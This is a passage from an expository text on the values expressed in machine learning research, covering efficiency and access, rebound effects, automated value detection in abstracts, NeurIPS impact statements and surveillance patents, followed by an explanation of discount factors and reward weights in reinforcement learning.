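One of the 100 papers, on neural architecture search, shows how easily people could misread the team's findings here. In this kind of research, a program looks for a good network design by trying many candidates. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) write that its computing demands are a "barrier-to-entry to researchers without access to large-scale computation". A blog post about *NAS-Bench-101* cites experiments that need 800 GPUs for weeks. To lower the barrier, Ying and colleagues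 trained about 423,000 network designs and published the results, so other researchers can look up how well a design did without training it themselves.

This is clearly an attempt to save computation so that more people can take part. It may not contradict Birhane and colleagues, who say that no paper presents *evidence* that efficiency helps "low-resource communities", because stating an aim is different from giving evidence that it worked, and a university laboratory with a modest budget may not be the kind of community they had in mind. But their finding doesn't mean that concern for access is absent from all the papers.

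### Wider access and a lasting lead

Efficiency research has also made it much cheaper to reach a given level of performance, which is evidence against the idea that it only helps the powerful. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed to the saving. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms alone halved the computation needed for this task about every nine months.

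They describe the consequences with a simple model. Let *i* be the money someone spends on computation for training, *f*ₕ the function that converts money into a number of operations, and *f*ₐ the function that converts operations into performance *p*. Then

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As chips and algorithms improve, it costs less to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

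Suppose a university laboratory spends $10,000 on training and a company spends $10 million, and training then becomes ten times as efficient. On the same budgets, the laboratory can now train a model that would have cost $100,000, and the company one that would have cost $100 million. The laboratory can train models it could not afford before, but the company can still afford 1,000 times as much training.

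Whether the performance gap between the biggest spender and smaller groups shrinks depends on the task. On a solved task such as reading handwritten digits, extra spending now hardly improves performance, so smaller groups can catch up. On tasks where performance can keep improving, the biggest spender keeps its lead and tends to discover new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues add that the biggest spenders have historically increased their budgets faster than others, and may keep their best improvements secret. Even a small lead can be very valuable where models compete directly, as in financial trading. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters lets other people use it without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues' own model is conceptual and its curves do not come from data, so we can't use it to determine which of these forces has been strongest.

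Birhane and colleagues claim both that scaling up makes the most powerful organisations' models less accessible to people without resources and that it makes those organisations harder to compete with. The newest models may well be too expensive for a small laboratory, but the ImageNet prices show that a fixed level of performance can quickly become affordable. The claim about competition fits the model better. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes scaling up as both spreading good open-source models and entrenching the power of large firms.

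Whether efficiency has helped poorer groups therefore depends partly on what one wants for them. For a clinic that needs a working tool, what $5 can buy matters most. Someone who worries about which companies will direct the technology has more reason to look at the gap between the clinic and the leading companies.

### Energy savings and total use

Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about energy, and it bears more on whether efficiency saves resources than on who benefits. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes a Google report that the energy used for a median text prompt in its Gemini apps fell by a factor of 33 in one year. Google has also said that rising energy demand from AI may make it harder to reduce emissions. Both can be true because total energy use depends on the number of prompts as well as the energy used per prompt.

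Economists call it a rebound effect when a saving leads to more use. If total consumption rises despite the saving, they often call it Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency must improve, and demand must be elastic, meaning that people use noticeably more of something when it gets cheaper.

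A rough calculation shows how total energy use depends on demand. Suppose the price of a prompt falls in proportion to its energy use, and the elasticity of demand is a constant *ε*. A 33-fold saving per prompt then multiplies the number of prompts by 33^*ε* and total energy use by 33^(*ε* − 1). If *ε* is 0.5, the total falls to about 17% of its earlier level. If *ε* is 1.2, the total doubles.

Developers do sometimes use efficiency gains to consume fewer resources. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, they turned toward smaller models and model compression after they had used up most of the high-quality training text and the returns from scaling diminished. The paper predicts that this restraint will not last, because newer reasoning models can generate their own training data. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which is more pessimistic, describes companies as systematically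 reinvesting their savings in larger markets and more production, and warns that cheaper training may lead researchers to run more experiments.

This supports the view that people use efficiency gains largely to scale up. But a rebound and centralization can each happen without the other. If a cheaper model attracted a million small businesses that could not afford the old one, total energy use might rise while access widened. A dominant company could cut its energy use while taking customers from its rivals. To test whether access has narrowed, researchers could follow the same group of poorly funded users for several years and record what they can train or run, what it costs them, how much they depend on a larger company's servers, and how far they are behind the best systems.

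## Values in larger collections of papers

All 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues annotated were highly cited, and the newest appeared in 2019. Other researchers have since searched hundreds of thousands of abstracts and introductions for similar values, and have read the discussions of societal effects that NeurIPS began to require from authors. These larger collections support the finding that authors in many parts of computer science advertise performance and a few related technical merits, but they are much less reliable evidence about rare values, such as concern for society.

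### Ten values in 226,600 abstracts

In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues examine whether different parts of computer science promote different values. Three of them read 100 abstracts and settled on ten values: performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, openness, simplicity, understanding, integrity (which covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics), societal implications and usability. They count a sentence as expressing a value if it conveys in any way why something is desirable or undesirable.

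The team picked 86 conferences and journals, with advice from 17 doctoral researchers, and downloaded 226,600 papers published from 2013 to 2022. They drew 12 abstracts from each venue and one sentence from each abstract, for a total of 1,032 sentences. Two team members labelled every sentence, one value at a time, and resolved disagreements through discussion. The team then listed words that indicate each value and tested the lists on about 310 sentences they had set aside. F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

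Jiang and colleagues also tried prompting language models with a few labelled examples. The word lists did better on at least five of the ten values, and the language models were slightly better on novelty and simplicity. This surprised the researchers, who used the word lists for everything that followed. They finished labelling in November 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current language models.

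Abstracts on computer architecture and operating systems emphasize efficiency and performance, while those in computer vision and other AI fields emphasize performance, generalizability and novelty. Fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology and human-computer interaction, mention openness more often than traditional fields do, and simplicity, efficiency and novelty less often. The values that Birhane and colleagues found in papers from two machine learning conferences are therefore partly those of computer science in general and partly those of AI.

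From 2013 to 2022, seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts from robotics, computer vision, language processing and machine learning. Abstracts in computing theory mentioned simplicity less, and those in traditional systems research hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI researchers have learned to state their values more clearly. Abstracts may instead have become more promotional, or longer, with more room to mention any value. Because seven values rose at once, a change in how researchers write seems more likely than a change in what they want.

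What the counts mean also depends on the phrases counted. Authors sometimes write "novel solution", but more often they imply novelty with a stock phrase such as "propose a technique". Most researchers proposing a technique will use words like these, whether or not they care much about being first. The efficiency category includes scalability, according to the definitions that later researchers took from this project, so the counts don't show whether authors value efficiency because it saves resources or because it lets them build larger systems.

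### Introductions from 11 communities

*Research Borderlands* (Bhatt, August and Antoniak, 2025) applied the same ten values to introductions, where authors have more room to argue for their work than in abstracts. It covers 81,178 introductions from 38 venues, grouped into 11 communities such as machine learning, education and information retrieval. August and Antoniak had also worked on the earlier study of abstracts.

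For each introduction they calculated the percentage of sentences that express each value, which gives a list of ten numbers. They compared two such lists, *a* and *b*, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₁₀*b*₁₀) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. A result of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions. Compared with the other communities, machine learning scored 0.88, language processing 0.97 and general AI conferences 0.99. Of these three, machine learning differs most from the other communities, though a single score cannot show which values account for the difference.

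Cosine similarity also gives rare values very little weight. Suppose two communities both mention performance in 40% of sentences and novelty in 30%, but one mentions society in 5% of sentences and the other never does. Their similarity is still about 0.995, close to the maximum of 1.

### Reading by hand or counting by machine

Birhane and colleagues had already argued against this kind of automation. They thought many values are subtle or depend on context, so keyword searches and simple classifiers miss new values, label known ones badly and skew the results toward values that are easy to spot. Their own classifiers worked poorly, but those had to recognise dozens of narrow labels, which is generally harder than recognising ten broad ones, as Jiang and colleagues did.

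The later results support the complaint about easy values. Bhatt and colleagues built their own word lists from the earlier team's labelled sentences. On test sentences, the lists' precision was 0.96 for fairness, 0.87 for generalizability and 0.83 for performance, but only 0.33 for societal implications, meaning that two of every three sentences flagged as being about society were not. The difficulty seems to depend more on vocabulary than on whether a value is technical or ethical. Papers that discuss fairness or privacy tend to use those words, but they can say in many different ways that research might help or harm a society.

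The precision of 0.33 is also hard to reconcile with the scores that Jiang and colleagues reported. F1 combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), so a list with a precision of 0.33 cannot score above 0.50 even if it finds every relevant sentence. The lowest F1 in the earlier project was 0.71. Either the two teams' word lists differ substantially, or the teams calculated their scores differently. With about 300 test sentences, a rare value may also have so few true examples that a handful of mistakes changes its score.

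False alarms distort trends as well as totals. Suppose 2% of sentences concern society, and a word list flags 80% of them but also 3.3% of all other sentences. It will flag about 4.8% of all sentences, with a precision of about 0.33. If authors then discuss society twice as often, the flagged share rises only to about 6.4%, so the doubling looks like an increase of about a third.

Hand annotation has weaknesses too. In the 100-paper study, agreement between annotators was moderate, and the work took six people more than a year, so the method would be impractical for 226,600 abstracts. A sensible approach would be to read a sample closely, use word lists only for values with a distinctive vocabulary, and keep checking the lists against new hand-labelled sentences.

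Both methods show that authors in AI fields routinely advertise performance, generalization and novelty, in ordinary papers as well as famous ones. They also often advertise efficiency, particularly in research on computer systems. Neither method supports a precise ranking of these values.

The finding that authors seldom mention society or possible harm still rests mainly on close reading, because the word lists are weakest for those topics. Building on past work and quantitative evidence, two other values that Birhane and colleagues found in most papers, are not on the list of ten. Bhatt and colleagues did measure quantitative evidence, but they counted only sentences that support a claim with numbers. These made up 0.47% of sentences in machine learning introductions, or about one sentence in every six or seven introductions. Birhane and colleagues found that 85% of papers uplift quantitative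 evidence, but they accepted sentences that merely announce an experiment. The two figures hardly conflict because they measure such different things.

### What authors wrote when they had to discuss impact

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. The statement did not count toward the page limit, which removed a common reason for omitting the subject. Authors who saw no foreseeable consequences could say so.

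Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and classed about 10% of the papers as opting out. They counted 45 of 74 ambiguous short statements as opt-outs, and the share could range from about 7% to 11% depending on how one classifies those statements. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications.

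The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. These counts are only a rough sign of optimism, since a sentence denying any negative impact also contains the word "negative".

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read the statements in random order to learn what they were about. They grouped passages by theme and stopped after 300 statements, when they were finding almost nothing new.

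| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Generalizability | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | 10.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 6.3% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 5.7% |

Even in a section about society, efficiency was the most common theme, and authors often presented it as good without explaining whom it would help. Some did explain, including one team that wrote that their faster method would let researchers analyze datasets that otherwise required a high-performance computing cluster. Birhane and colleagues looked for this kind of benefit to poorer groups, although this example is also a prediction rather than evidence.

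Privacy and bias were far more prominent than the 100-paper study would suggest, since only two of its papers mentioned negative potential. Nanayakkara and colleagues conclude that the requirement drew attention to a neglected subject. The two samples differ in year and in how researchers chose the papers, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, many researchers could name social consequences of their work when a conference asked for them, so earlier papers probably omitted them more out of convention than because researchers couldn't think of any.

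A small survey of 50 researchers, cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues, found that most spent less than two hours on their statement. Some statements mostly described benefits and added a brief caveat near the end. One closed by noting that any reinforcement learning method might be put to military use. Others described only technical contributions. Twenty-four percent of the statements indicated who should act to prevent harm, often the practitioners or companies that would later use the method.

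NeurIPS reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and the conference passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. Authors who expected this scrutiny had reason both to mention risks and to make them sound manageable.

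In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. The 2020 statements therefore come from one unusual year, in which nearly everybody had to answer the same open question.

### Computer vision papers and surveillance patents

All these projects examine what authors write about their own work. Another way to learn what research is for is to look at who builds on it. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) did this for computer vision, the study of how to get computers to interpret images, by tracing papers to the patents that cite them. Two of the team had also worked with Birhane on the study of 100 papers. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2025, covers more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Nature Asia (2025).

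The team read 100 papers and 100 citing patents by hand. Clark, in *Computer vision research feeds surveillance tech as patent links spike 5×*, reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data relating to humans. If these were simple random samples, the margins of error would be about six or seven percentage points, too small to cast doubt on the large majorities. But every paper in this part of the analysis had been cited by a patent, and papers that no patent cites may well be about people less often.

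The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The field also published far more papers overall by the 2010s, so that increase alone overstates any shift in the field's focus toward surveillance.

The wording of papers can affect a count of the values in them. Authors often refer to people as "objects", as 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* reported from the 2023 version. "Object" is the field's ordinary term for whatever a program detects, so an author who uses it isn't necessarily hiding anything. But a reader who searches for words about people or society would miss a paper that describes tracking pedestrians as tracking objects. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, describes the language more harshly, as a way to normalise surveillance and even hide it.

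Patents are better evidence of use than a paper's introduction, but they are still indirect. A company can patent an invention and never build it, and extracting data about people includes much more than spying on them. For example, a delivery robot's camera extracts data about people so that the robot can avoid hitting them. The same detection system could also be used to track one person across a city, so a patent can enable surveillance without mentioning it. To establish what happened in practice, researchers would need to trace products and contracts as well as citations.

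A citation also does not show that the researchers wanted or foresaw the later use. If the robot firm's engineers publish their camera system as a safety improvement and a police supplier cites it in a patent ten years later, the patent is some evidence of the method's consequences but very little evidence of the engineers' reasons.

### Whether a stated value guided the work

Authors' statements of value are not much better evidence of their reasons, because researchers often decide how to present a project after finishing it. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who write for several communities, and nine said they emphasize different contributions depending on the audience. One said that a certain way of writing makes a paper "with the same results" much more likely to be accepted. In the team's wider survey, 66 of 78 respondents had adapted a paper for another community, and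 they nearly always changed the introduction. A count of values in introductions would assign different values to two such versions of a paper, even with identical experiments.

Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors had most likely written their impact statements near the end of their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the work was well advanced. Statements written that late could hardly have influenced which problem the authors chose or which data they collected.

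Bhatt and colleagues asked several language models, all now old, to rewrite paper introductions for a different community. The models adopted the new community's vocabulary, but they also made the text shorter and harder to read for every community. If many authors edit their papers this way, some changes in later counts of values in papers will come from the models.

To find out whether a value guided a project, researchers would have to examine decisions in which upholding it meant giving up something else. If a team praises efficiency, for example, researchers could check whether it ever chose a slightly less accurate model because the better one used ten times as much energy. Early drafts, records of abandoned experiments and interviews during the project could provide this evidence. So could the settings in the finished system, which determine how much of one outcome the system gives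 up for another, regardless of the values stated in the paper's introduction.

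## Discount factors: how much later rewards count

The return defined earlier adds up an agent's rewards with equal weight. Most reinforcement learning systems instead multiply each reward by a power of the discount factor γ, a number usually between 0 and 1. If the agent receives a reward *r*ₜ after *t* steps, its discounted return is

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … = Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ

With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 every reward counts equally, regardless of when it comes. Any value in between sets an implied trade-off between sooner and later rewards, much as the ratio of two reward weights sets one between outcomes at the same time.

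### How quickly rewards lose weight

The half-life is the number of steps *h* after which a reward counts half as much. Solving γʰ = 0.5 gives

*h* = ln(0.5) / ln(γ)

Researchers also describe γ by its effective horizon, the sum of all the weights. Call that sum *S* = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying it by γ removes the first term, so *S* − γ*S* = 1, and therefore

*S* = 1 / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99, the half-life is about 69 steps and the effective horizon is 100 steps. "Horizon" is slightly misleading, because steps after the hundredth still carry about 37% of the total weight.

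Suppose an agent can have 10 points now or 20 points in 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the 20 points are worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 7.3, so taking the 10 points scores higher. With γ = 0.999, they are worth about 18.1, so waiting scores higher. The two options tie at a γ of about 0.9931, so an engineer who rounded 0.994 to 0.99 would reverse the decision. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards worth over 10% more.

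A half-life in steps means little until someone says how long a step lasts.

| γ | Half-life in steps | Effective horizon in steps | Half-life at ten steps a second | Half-life at one step a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.7 seconds | 6.6 days |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 7 seconds | 69 days |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 69 seconds | 1.9 years |

Suppose the delivery robot's controller picks a movement ten times a second and its engineers use γ = 0.99. An event one minute away is 600 steps away, so its weight is about 0.0024. The collision penalty of 9,999 points, which matched what the city would tolerate, therefore counts for only about 24 points when the collision is one minute away.

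If the engineers then install a faster computer that makes 20 decisions a second and leave γ alone, the half-life falls from 7 seconds to 3.5. They have changed how far ahead the robot should plan, perhaps without noticing. To keep the old half-life, they would need to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995. In general, the new γ is the old γ raised to the ratio of the new step length to the old one.

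### Why engineers discount

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes discounting that is inherent in a problem from "artificial" discounting, which is part of the method for solving it. There are several good reasons to use artificial discounting.

One reason to discount later rewards is to keep their sum finite. A robot that earns one point per step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, and so does a robot that earns two, so their totals cannot be used to rank them. If no reward exceeds *r*ₘₐₓ and the discount factor γ is below 1, the discounted return cannot exceed *r*ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ).

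Discounting also guarantees that a standard method of calculation will work. The method starts with a guess *V* at the value of every state (every situation the agent can be in) and repeatedly improves it with the Bellman operator:

new *V*(*s*) = the largest, over actions *a*, of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the average of *V* over the next states]

Every guess on the right-hand side is multiplied by γ, so two sets of guesses that differ by at most *d* in any state will differ by at most γ*d* after one update. This makes the update a contraction, in mathematical terms. Repeating it brings any starting guesses to the same answer, and each update reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size. About 44 updates are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its original size when γ is 0.9, compared with about 460 at 0.99 and 4,600 at 0.999. Engineers who want a longer horizon therefore usually need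 more computation.

Discounting also reduces variance. A learning agent estimates how good an action was from what happened afterwards, but much of what happens a thousand steps later has nothing to do with that action. Giving later rewards less weight makes the estimate steadier but biases it against actions whose benefits come slowly.

For a related reason, engineers use a low γ for regularization, which means simplifying what a system learns so that it does not fit chance patterns in its data. With little data, estimates of distant consequences may be so poor that ignoring them gives better results even over the long run. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a theoretical result that a lower γ is likely to help when rewards are rare, because it reduces errors in estimated values more than it distorts the goal.

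These are all reasons to use a γ below 1 in calculations, but they do not imply that a collision tomorrow matters less than one today.

### Discounting as a preference

Economists usually interpret γ in the same formula as a fact about a person's preferences, which they try to estimate. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces this interpretation to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a constant discount factor from assumptions about preferences. The main assumptions are stationarity, which means that preferences depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates, and impatience, which means preferring to get the same reward earlier. Rawat observes that reinforcement learning researchers often treat γ as a tuning parameter.

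Some common settings look extreme if taken as preferences. Someone with γ = 0.99 per day would give up 1 point today only in return for at least 39 points a year from now. Few people would choose that rate for a pension fund, though it might suit a shop whose stock spoils within days.

γ can also describe a risk. If something outside the agent's control ends the run with probability 1 − γ at every step, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. This reading is easy to check against the facts. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 would mean that the delivery robot survives for ten seconds on average. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the risk depends on what the agent does, as it surely does for a robot that can drive into traffic.

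### What consistent preferences require

A constant γ is mathematically convenient. Pitis uses seven axioms to examine whether rational preferences must take that form. The axioms concern "prospects", each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there.

- Asymmetry: an agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A.
- Negative transitivity: an agent that does not prefer A to B, and does not prefer B to C, does not prefer A to C.
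- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that produce the same course of events are equally good, whatever they would do in situations that never arise.
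- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its plans for what follows an action in the same order before and after taking it.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for *n* steps and then switching to another approaches, as *n* grows, the value of following the first policy forever.

The first four are standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they allow a number *U* to represent how good each prospect is. Dynamic consistency then links one step to the next. The utility of "take action *a*, then follow policy Π" must rank policies in the same order as the expected utility of following Π from the next state. Two expected-utility scales that agree on every gamble can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The constant acts as the reward and the multiplier as the discount:

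*U*(*s*, *a* then Π) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Γ(*s*, *a*) × the average of *U*(*s*′, Π) over next states *s*′

The argument does not require Γ to be the same for every state and action, or to stay below 1. Γ can exceed 1 at some steps, so that what follows counts for more, as long as horizon continuity holds. Earlier economists had derived the same equation but capped the multiplier at 1, because repeating a step with a multiplier above 1 forever would give an infinite value. Pitis replies that an agent need not evaluate sequences that can't happen, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening move again and again.

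A constant γ can rank options in the wrong order. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back up, and plans that include jumps have their own utilities. Pitis fits a standard model with γ = 0.9 to the best behaviour and finds that it values the high path at −30 and the middle path at −20, which reverses their order. Every other constant γ below 1 also reverses it.

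For any constant γ below 1, some reward function reproduces the best policy and its value, so the reversal affects only the ranking of worse policies. A perfect optimizer would never need that ranking, but trained agents are seldom perfect. An agent that cannot find the low path would choose the worse of the other two.

An ordinary constant γ satisfies all seven axioms, but they don't determine its value, so someone who accepts them all still has to decide how much next year matters. People also dispute some of the axioms, particularly independence and dynamic consistency.

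### The Procrastinator's Peril

A single system often serves several objectives, and each may call for a different discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses an example called the Procrastinator's Peril to show what can go wrong. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play earns 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, because the pleasure of play is mostly immediate. A day of work earns 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted returns from work and play.

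| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent repeats the calculation, gets the same answer and plays again. Although it chooses the best available plan every morning, it ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

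Pitis shows that objectives must be combined as a weighted sum, given the expected utility axioms and the mild condition that the combination ranks two prospects equally whenever every objective does. If the weights are fixed, dynamic consistency also requires the combined discount to equal each objective's own discount, which is impossible when those discounts differ. This problem could affect a household robot that serves a patient and an impatient member of the same family.

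The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After a day of play, the agent multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. On the second morning, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned.

This restores consistency by letting the first day's preferences decide everything afterwards. That may be reasonable for one person's week but is much less so for a system that serves several generations. Pitis therefore suggests gradually reducing the influence of old preferences. In a version of the example where the agent slowly comes to value playing every ten days, one setting gives the first day 3.198 of a possible 3.200 points and still lets the agent change its habits after about 50 days. Pitis calls the choice of a discount for the combined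 objective a normative question and leaves it open.

### Average reward

Engineers can avoid γ entirely by maximizing the long-run average reward per step:

average = the limit, as *T* grows, of (*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ₋₁) / *T*, with *t* = *T*

Maximizing average reward per step suits a process that goes on indefinitely and keeps returning to the same situations, such as running a lift or a warehouse. The tenth year counts as much as the first, and there is no γ to change by mistake.

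But the average also implies a trade-off, because it gives no weight to a reward that comes only once. Dividing by an ever larger *T* reduces that reward's share to zero. By this standard, 10 points now and 20 points in 100 steps are equally good if neither recurs. A delivery robot that injures someone in its first week and then drives perfectly forever would have the same average as one that never injured anybody. In the Procrastinator's Peril, Pitis considers a similar objective that ignores when things happen. The best unchanging policy under it is to work every day, although playing once would please the first day's planner and harm no one later.

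A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ above some threshold. This criterion avoids the problem of one-off rewards because it takes early rewards into account when policies have the same average reward. A Blackwell optimal policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite, but according to Dewanto and Gallagher, the threshold is hard to find and differs between environments.

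### Wrong discounts and inferred preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour, and the result depends on the discount factor the observer assumes. Suppose a woman takes 10 points now over some benefit 100 steps away. An observer who assumes γ = 0.999 concludes that the later benefit is worth less than about 11 points to her. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 can conclude only that it is worth less than about 27. The first observer may mistake impatience for a lack of interest, and a system built on that conclusion might stop offering her the benefit.

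Watching her longer may not expose the mistake. For any constant γ, some reward function reproduces the best policy, so an observer who assumes the wrong discount can often still find rewards that fit. The error may appear only when someone uses those rewards in a new setting. If the observer already knows the rewards, the discount is easier to recover. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, gives an algorithm that takes a complete policy and finds every γ for which that policy is optimal. The result is a range, because many discounts can lead to the same behaviour.

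Much behavioural research suggests that people do not discount at a constant rate, which makes them harder still to model. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after *t* steps the weight 1/(1 + *kt*). In their example, *k* is 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership is better than going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

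An observer who assumes a constant discount might conclude that this person simply enjoys owning a membership card. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for people who discount this way, even unlimited observations of behaviour are not enough to identify the correct optimal policy. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "correct" means, since the person's preferences when buying the membership differ from their preferences at the gym.

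### When γ is only a solver setting

The main reply to all these worries is that γ often doesn't reflect what anyone wants. Suppose the delivery firm trains controllers with γ set to 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, runs each for a full working day, scores deliveries and collisions without discounting, and keeps the best controller. The test then reflects the firm's judgment about time, and γ is a training setting like the learning rate. Dewanto and Gallagher report that researchers typically measure final performance by undiscounted return, so the reply applies to much of the published work.

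In an experiment on a small grid, the critical value of γ, judged by long-run average reward, was about 0.83. Lower values led to worse policies, and higher values slowed learning. An engineer who chose 0.83 over a higher value there would save training time without worsening the final result.

The reply is strong, but an undiscounted test has a horizon too. A ten-minute test gives no weight to the damage from a driving style that wears out the motor in a year. The firm can also choose only among the policies that training produces. If every γ it tries has a half-life of a few seconds, all of those policies may neglect later effects.

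If the score that people use to choose between finished policies includes the discount, γ is part of the goal. If it does not, it matters whether anyone used that score to compare several values of γ, and whether they adjusted γ when the step length changed. An untested γ can still determine what the system does, even if everyone on the team regards it as a technical detail.

It also helps to check whether γ changes the best policy. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues describe a problem with four states and two actions in which the best policy changes at γ = 0.38 and again at 0.91. Choosing between 0.5 and 0.8 therefore makes no difference to the best policy, but choosing between 0.90 and 0.92 does. When the policies differ, the designers can compare them and explain which they prefer. If they prefer one because it delivers more parcels over the year, that is a reason to treat γ as a solver setting.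 If their reason is that customers would rather have their parcels today, that is a time preference, and they should ask the customers whether it is true.

### Language models and the end of the episode

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly sets γ to 1. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human ratings, without a discount. The basic form of GRPO, a training method DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also has no discount. It gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit for the final score. Large developers seldom publish these settings for their newest models, so whether those models use a discount is less certain.

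With a discount per token, training would strongly favour getting to the point over working through a problem. At γ = 0.99, a reward's weight would halve every 69 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so a reward for a correct result at the end of a 1,000-token answer would have only about 0.00004 of its full weight at the beginning. A developer who wants shorter answers can penalize length directly, which is much easier for other people to see and question.

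Setting γ to 1 is possible because these tasks end. Pitis describes the convention in reinforcement learning as using a γ below 1 for tasks that continue indefinitely and a γ of 1 for episodes, which are runs that end. For a language model, the episode is often a single answer, and the reward covers nothing that happens after it. The weights on rewards resemble those in what Skalse and Abate call bounded planning, where rewards count fully for a fixed number of steps and not at all after that.

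Developers therefore now make the judgment about time when they choose where an episode ends, rather than when they set γ. If training ends each episode when a user rates the answer, it gives no weight to whether the advice still looks good a month later. Extending the episode to a whole conversation would give the model credit for asking a useful question early, but might also reward it for keeping the user talking. For an agent that writes software, ending the episode when the program passes its tests gives no weight to the people who maintain it. A developer could instead end the episode after other people have spent a few weeks trying to maintain the program, but that is slow and expensive.

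## Reward weights: how much of one outcome is traded for another

The weights in a reward function set exchange rates between different kinds of outcome, such as speed and safety, as a discount factor does between sooner and later rewards. Designers usually measure each outcome, multiply it by a weight and add up the results:

*G* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

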